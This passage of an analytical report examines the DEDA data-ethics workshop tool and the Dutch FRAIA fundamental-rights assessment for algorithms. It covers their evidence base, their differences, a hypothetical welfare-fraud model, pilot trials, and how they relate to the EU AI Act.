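Siffels and colleagues connect these cases to ethics washing, a term they take from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. It means that an organisation regulates its own ethics so that politicians and the public need not get involved. A DEDA session can easily be used this way. The team can truthfully tell the council that it has discussed the ethical issues with university experts, and the council may then see no reason to discuss them itself. The written record, which is supposed to make the project accountable, can serve as proof that everything is in order.

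The developers reply that their moderators warn against this, telling participants that DEDA cannot replace a political debate and that they will not declare any project to be right. According to Siffels and colleagues, most groups understand, although at three workshops the municipality still asked them how it should implement the results. The warning is useful, but a group that downloads the poster and runs its own session may never hear it. The school also weakens the warning by calling DEDA an "ethical impact assessment" in its 2021 study, because the term sounds like something a project can pass.

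The February 2019 notes record project managers' reluctance, but also a discussion that flowed easily because people with data skills and people who knew the subject were both present. A reluctant group can evidently have a good discussion, so compulsion does not fully explain the problem. The group could no longer redesign the project at that stage, so a council that makes ethical reviews compulsory should probably also say when they must take place.

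### Who starts, and who follows up

The study with the VNG could have shown what happens after a DEDA workshop, but only three municipalities held one, two of them online. In late 2019, Utrecht Data School selected Almere, The Hague, Eindhoven, Heusden, Hilversum, Leeuwarden and Rotterdam. Its researchers planned to spend time alongside officials and observe how DEDA affected their daily work. After the pandemic began, Hilversum withdrew because it had lost its project leader, the other officials began working from home, and projects slowed down or stopped. Some projects had not been ready for a session anyway.

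The researchers turned to a broader subject, the conditions for responsible data projects, and studied it through interviews and documents. They still concluded that DEDA makes a positive contribution. Three workshops are too few to support that conclusion, which relies mostly on the school's experience in earlier years and on van Wijk's thesis.

That experience still indicates who asks for DEDA. It is usually one person or a small group working on a data project who notice that nobody is giving them guidance on ethics. They may be data scientists, policy officers, data protection officers or managers. Requests rarely come from senior management and almost never from politicians. Voluntary sessions therefore mostly reach projects that somebody already worries about. Projects whose whole team is enthusiastic may need the questions more, but are less likely to get them. A requirement like Utrecht's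 can reach such projects, though it also brings in managers who do not want to take part.

Data protection officers often tell the school that a DEDA session makes the DPIA faster and easier. They also like sharing the responsibility, since colleagues tend to treat ethics as a privacy matter and leave it to them. The time saving is plausible, because after a session the team has already described its data, its purpose and many of the risks. However, the school does not say how many officers told it this, and nobody has compared how long a DPIA takes with and without DEDA. Many officers seem to have been too busy to attend, and they might see it differently.

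The effect of a workshop can fade quickly. The group is responsible for carrying out the action points, but some are beyond its power. For instance, if a session reveals that nobody in the organisation is clearly responsible for data projects, a project team can't fix that. The person who arranged the workshop often has no authority over other departments. The school therefore expects the interest in ethics to fade soon unless both management and politicians take it up.

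Utrecht Data School also argues that if nobody carries out an essential action point, the group has in effect decided that the project cannot proceed. This rule is sensible but works only if someone checks, and DEDA doesn't make anyone responsible for checking. None of the four studies counts how many action points organisations completed, and Siffels and colleagues say they do not know what organisations did with the results. The closest thing to independent evidence is the Utrecht court of audit's 2025 finding that the City keeps poor track of the improvements its ethical tests call for. The court was not assessing DEDA specifically, but its finding fits the school's own pessimism.

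### Vague questions and inconsistent decisions

The Open Rights Group objects to DEDA's questions, presumably because it considers open questions too vague to guide anyone. Franzke and colleagues cite their own experience and their survey in reply. The survey doesn't address the objection, because none of its five statements is about whether the questions were clear.

Van Wijk's evidence is more relevant and partly supports the critics. He watched a workshop in The Hague in which officials practised on an example about pupils who leave school early. The officials regularly asked what a question meant, and the moderators had to step in when the group got stuck. In Woudenberg, all the respondents said they had needed the moderator from Utrecht Data School, mainly to explain the questions, and none had used the handbook. People at Nictiz weren't sure whether the questions on algorithms applied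 to a project without one, and at first thought that DEDA was only for big data. But one respondent in Woudenberg had expected a lofty discussion and was surprised that the factual questions led to the ethical ones by themselves. The questions seem to work when someone is there to explain them, so DEDA probably works much less well for a group that uses the poster without an experienced moderator.

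Two teams using DEDA can decide the same case differently. The developers see this as a stage towards greater consistency. In their view, detailed discussions of particular cases lead to more general insights, which feed into best practices and regulation. Courts develop law in a similar way, but they publish their judgments, whereas the record of a DEDA session usually stays inside the organisation.

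There was little sign of such learning by 2021. In the six remaining municipalities, Utrecht Data School found no documents that set out an ethical framework, and officials had to start from scratch on every project. This is weak evidence against the tool, because only half of these municipalities held a DEDA workshop during the study, but the developers' reply is still a hope. Some differences between cities are legitimate, because their councils were elected to pursue different values. It is harder to justify a difference that arises only because one group included a data protection officer and the other did not.

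## How did DEDA lead to Utrecht's human-rights impact assessment for algorithms?

In 2020, Data School responded to a call from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. Muis told Utrecht University that this was in the aftermath of the child benefits scandal, in which the tax service had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The ministry commissioned the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA; in Dutch, Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or IAMA), a questionnaire that a team uses to decide whether an algorithm's benefits justify its effects on people's rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the university tested the questionnaire in early 2021 with Amsterdam, Rotterdam, the tax service and the National Office for Identity Data. The Dutch edition appeared later that year.

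The English translation, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has four authors, all from Utrecht University: the law professor Janneke Gerards, Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Muis. Schäfer and Muis had already worked on DEDA, but Franzke, its other originator, is not an author. The research consultancy Dialogic says in its *Development Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) that it also contributed to the first edition, but it is not listed as an author.

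### What FRAIA owes to DEDA

Neither instrument's own documents describe FRAIA as a descendant of DEDA. FRAIA's first edition lists the tools that each part built on, including the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, the Court of Audit's framework for algorithms and the DPIA. DEDA does not appear in those lists, the literature list or the endnotes. In the interview with Utrecht University, Muis and Schäfer present the two as separate projects. The claim that DEDA led to FRAIA is therefore an inference from their shared people and methods.

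It is reasonable to infer that DEDA influenced FRAIA. In both, a mixed group discusses open questions aloud, a moderator keeps the discussion going, and someone writes down the answers. Some of the questions also match. In the first edition of FRAIA, the team had to consider whether a graph or dashboard represented the algorithm's output correctly. This is an unusual topic for a fundamental-rights assessment, but DEDA has a whole cluster of questions on it.

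The second edition of FRAIA, from February 2026, is even closer to DEDA. Its new questions cover function creep, opting out and employees losing their skills, which also appear on DEDA's October 2025 poster. Muis and Julia Straatman worked on both. Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, who edited DEDA's 4.0 handbook, also draw lessons from running FRAIA sessions in *Responsible AI innovation in the public sector* (2025). But many people working on AI ethics were discussing these subjects by then, so the shared questions are weaker evidence of a connection than the shared staff.

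### The five parts of FRAIA

The second edition of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) has 68 numbered questions in four parts, followed by a closing part.

In part 1 ("Why?"), the team states the problem, the goal, the public values that the algorithm may promote or harm, the legal basis and who is responsible. Part 2 ("What?") covers the algorithm and its data, including how good the results have to be and what errors could lead to. Part 3 ("How?") covers what employees do with the output, how residents can report a problem and whom the algorithm affects. Part 4 is the test of fundamental rights. In part 5, the team weighs everything and writes its advice.

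In part 1, the team must stop the project if EU law prohibits the system, if the algorithm would affect people's rights and no clear law provides for the public task it serves, or if the organisation cannot properly settle who is responsible for what. The first edition required the law to explicitly allow the use of an algorithm, but now the law only has to establish the task. A municipality can nearly always point to a statutory task, so this requirement will probably stop few projects.

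The test in part 4 has five steps:

1. **Which rights are affected?** The whole team brainstorms about rights that the algorithm could harm or protect, then keeps those on which it will realistically have an effect.
2. **What does existing law say?** A lawyer checks the rules on AI, privacy and equal treatment, and looks for court rulings with concrete criteria. If these settle the matter, the team goes straight to part 5.
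3. **How serious is the infringement?** The team considers how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it, and rates the infringement as serious, medium or light.
4. **Is the algorithm effective?** The team estimates how likely it is to achieve its goals, and whether that is enough given the seriousness of the infringement.
5. **Is it necessary?** The team looks for other ways to reach the same goals and for changes that would make the infringement less serious.

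If the team concludes at step 4 or 5 that using the algorithm would be unreasonable, it has to rethink its plan. Proportionality in the narrow sense, whether the benefits outweigh the harm, comes last, in part 5.

The rating in step 3 matters most because it determines how much proof the team needs afterwards. The first edition illustrated the ratings with limits on freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, classing a full lockdown enforced with fines as a serious infringement, a partial lockdown as a medium one, and a duty to report an event as a light one. A serious infringement is acceptable only if the algorithm will probably work very well and there is no adequate alternative. For a light one, a small improvement may be enough.

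However, the people who choose the rating are largely the people who want to build the algorithm. If they call a serious infringement "medium", they have a lower standard to meet. Gerards and colleagues concede that the final weighing can never be completely rational, since nobody can objectively compare cost savings with privacy. The explanatory document, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends a moderator with no stake in the case, which helps, although the moderator does not set the rating.

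### How the two instruments differ

| | DEDA 4.0 | FRAIA, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the ethical problems of any data project | Decide whether an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights is acceptable |
| Timing | While the team can still change the design | The same, but only once the type of algorithm is roughly known |
| Participants | Four to eight people from different professions | Four to seven, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer |
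| Time | One session of three to four hours | Five to six hours over several sessions, plus legal research |
| Questions | 49 open questions, starting from participants' own values | 68 open questions, starting from the problem and the goal |
| Law | Participants name the relevant laws and check whether there is a DPIA | The team applies the relevant laws and court rulings |
| Outcome | Conditions for going ahead, and action points | Written advice to the responsible official or politician, who decides |

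DEDA and FRAIA differ more in their outcomes than in their questions. A FRAIA team has to write down which risks will remain after it has taken all its measures, and the responsible official or politician then has to accept or reject them. Each action point also gets a named owner, which DEDA's developers no longer require in version 4.0. Still, FRAIA is of little use to an organisation that has not yet decided whether it wants an algorithm. A team with no idea what type of algorithm it will use is supposed to stop at the start of part 2.

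### A model that looks for welfare fraud

Suppose a municipality wants a model to choose which welfare recipients its staff should investigate for undeclared income.

A DEDA group would probably soon question the data, because the municipality only knows about fraud among people it has already investigated. The model would therefore reflect whom investigators used to suspect as well as who committed fraud. Each new investigation would add to the data and could reinforce the pattern. The group would also discuss what happens to somebody the model flags, whether that person can object, and whether the responsible alderman or alderwoman knows about the plan. It might agree to continue only if staff also investigate some people at random, which would show whether the model is better than chance.

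A FRAIA team would discuss most of this in parts 2 and 3. Part 4 would add a legal test. The model affects data protection, private life, equal treatment and the right to good administration, which includes the right to know the reasons for a decision. The lawyer would look for court rulings and find the SyRI judgment. If the municipality planned to keep its model as closed to outside checks as SyRI was, the project would face a serious legal problem before anyone had rated the infringement. To check for discrimination, the team could also use NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms that NL Digital Government announced in July 2026.

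If the law did not settle the matter, the seriousness of the infringement would depend partly on what happens after a match. A letter asking for a payslip is much less serious than an unannounced home visit.

The last two steps are easy to confuse, and invented figures show the difference. Say staff can do 200 investigations a year:

| How staff choose whom to investigate | Fraud cases found |
|---|---|
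| At random | 10 |
| With a model that uses no family or neighbourhood data | 26 |
| With the full model | 30 |

The full model looks very effective because it raises the number of cases found each year from 10 to 30. But the simpler model finds 26 and is less intrusive. To show that the full model is necessary, the municipality would have to justify collecting data on the families and neighbourhoods of all its welfare recipients to find four more cases a year. That will be hard if the infringement is serious. A DEDA group could also think of the simpler model, but DEDA doesn't require it to make this comparison or to drop the full model if the result is unfavourable.

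### Fifteen trials

FRAIA was still relatively unknown two years after publication, according to an interview by the Government of the Netherlands (2024). The ministry therefore paid for trials in 2023. Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, the national government's team of technology specialists, supervised them. Straatman and colleagues write in their introduction that each organisation supervised eight, but their table lists fifteen trials, seven of them supervised by the Gilde. Eight trials took place at municipalities. Other participants included the tax service, the military police, the Education Inspectorate and two provinces. One participant, the Open State Foundation, is not a public body and had not finished its trial when the report appeared.

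The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an intake and an evaluation. That was ample for many cases, but in others the team ran out of time, and the supervisors disagreed about whether this mattered. The Gilde found there was often only time to discuss data quality and performance in the abstract, while the university thought organisations should do the deeper work themselves afterwards.

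Participants who had been sceptical were "always positively surprised afterwards". Some appreciated the different perspectives or said the discussions had led to unexpected insights. But participants found the process slow and some questions unclear or irrelevant. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and one participant did not understand why they had to attend. Several organisations could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm. Every participating organisation wanted a quick scan to show beforehand whether a full FRAIA was necessary.

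These results have the same weakness as most of the evidence on DEDA. Muis co-wrote both FRAIA and the report on it, and all the organisations had volunteered. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the feedback more positive and kept very controversial algorithms out of the trials. Nearly all the algorithms already existed, so the trials provide little evidence on whether FRAIA improves a design early on. The report also doesn't include the number of algorithms that organisations changed or abandoned as a result.

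The results of some trials are a good argument for keeping DEDA. In these trials, the algorithm infringed no fundamental right, but the discussion uncovered ethical problems so serious that the team had to take the case back to the people responsible. With a stricter focus on rights, the team might have missed them. Straatman and colleagues rely on good moderators to leave room to discuss such problems.

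The second edition follows some of the trials' recommendations. It has space for action points and clearer advice on whom to invite. The explanations are now in a separate document, which makes the questionnaire shorter (52 pages instead of 99), although the two documents together are about as long as the original. FRAIA and the DPIA remain separate, even though most organisations had complained that they overlap. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* confirms that the firm worked on this edition with the university.

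### Is FRAIA compulsory?

According to Straatman and colleagues, a House of Representatives motion sought to make human-rights assessments mandatory only for algorithms that evaluate people or help make decisions about them, and gave FRAIA as an example. Utrecht University's account is too broad, since it says parliament has passed several resolutions to make FRAIA itself mandatory for all public-sector algorithms. Another motion called for organisations to publish the assessment results in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of its algorithms. The Senate also wanted organisations to repeat the assessments.

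The cabinet replied that the government must assess all new high-risk AI and algorithms it develops, and that organisations can publish the results in the register. But in late 2025 the ministry was still recommending FRAIA "or a comparable instrument", and was only exploring whether to make an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm.

European law goes further for some systems. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses a high-risk AI system. The legal category "high-risk" includes many systems used for policing, recruitment and allocating benefits. The duty applies to public bodies and companies that provide public services, except when the system helps run critical infrastructure. It also applies to organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or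 to set prices for life and health insurance.

The organisation has to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm it could do them. It also has to explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

This duty was set to start in August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most to public bodies.

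A completed FRAIA probably covers the content of the assessment required by Article 27. Gerards and colleagues marked each question with an icon for the corresponding requirement, and the questions match the list in the law. But this is their own judgement, and no official EU template existed when they wrote the second edition. Filling in FRAIA also does not notify the authority. A public body may be unable to answer some questions about generative AI because suppliers often do not disclose a model's training data.

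FRAIA also covers algorithms outside the AI Act. Fixed rules that officials write for selecting welfare recipients may not legally count as AI, although they can harm people just as much as a trained model can. A Dutch requirement to assess all such algorithms would therefore go beyond European law.

### DEDA for researchers and for the media

Data School continued to develop DEDA alongside FRAIA, and had already adapted DEDA for other users. In 2017, Utrecht University's Institute for Cultural Inquiry commissioned an online version for researchers. *DEDA for Research* (Schäfer, Franzke and colleagues, 2017) keeps the open questions and lets researchers save their answers to justify their decisions. It does not give a complete overview of the law or advice on managing data. The survey has 218 questions, although many are probably follow-ups that most users never see. Researchers can also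 complete it alone, without the discussion between colleagues that DEDA's developers consider essential.

A version for the media is more recent. According to an announcement by the Centre for Digital Humanities, Utrecht University, the publisher DPG Media contributed money, expertise and real cases. It planned to finish the tool with Data School by the end of 2025 and make it available to the whole sector from 2026. It is unclear whether they have released it, since the Centre's *Data School tools* lists DEDA and FRAIA but no media version.

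In the 4.0 handbook for government, Data School places DEDA alongside the AI Act and the DPIA. The handbook explains that an algorithm outside the AI Act can have as much impact as one the Act covers, and discusses the Act's requirement that employees understand the AI they use. But it does not mention FRAIA, so a team that discovers in a DEDA session that its system is high-risk must rely on the moderator to mention that Utrecht has an instrument for the next step.
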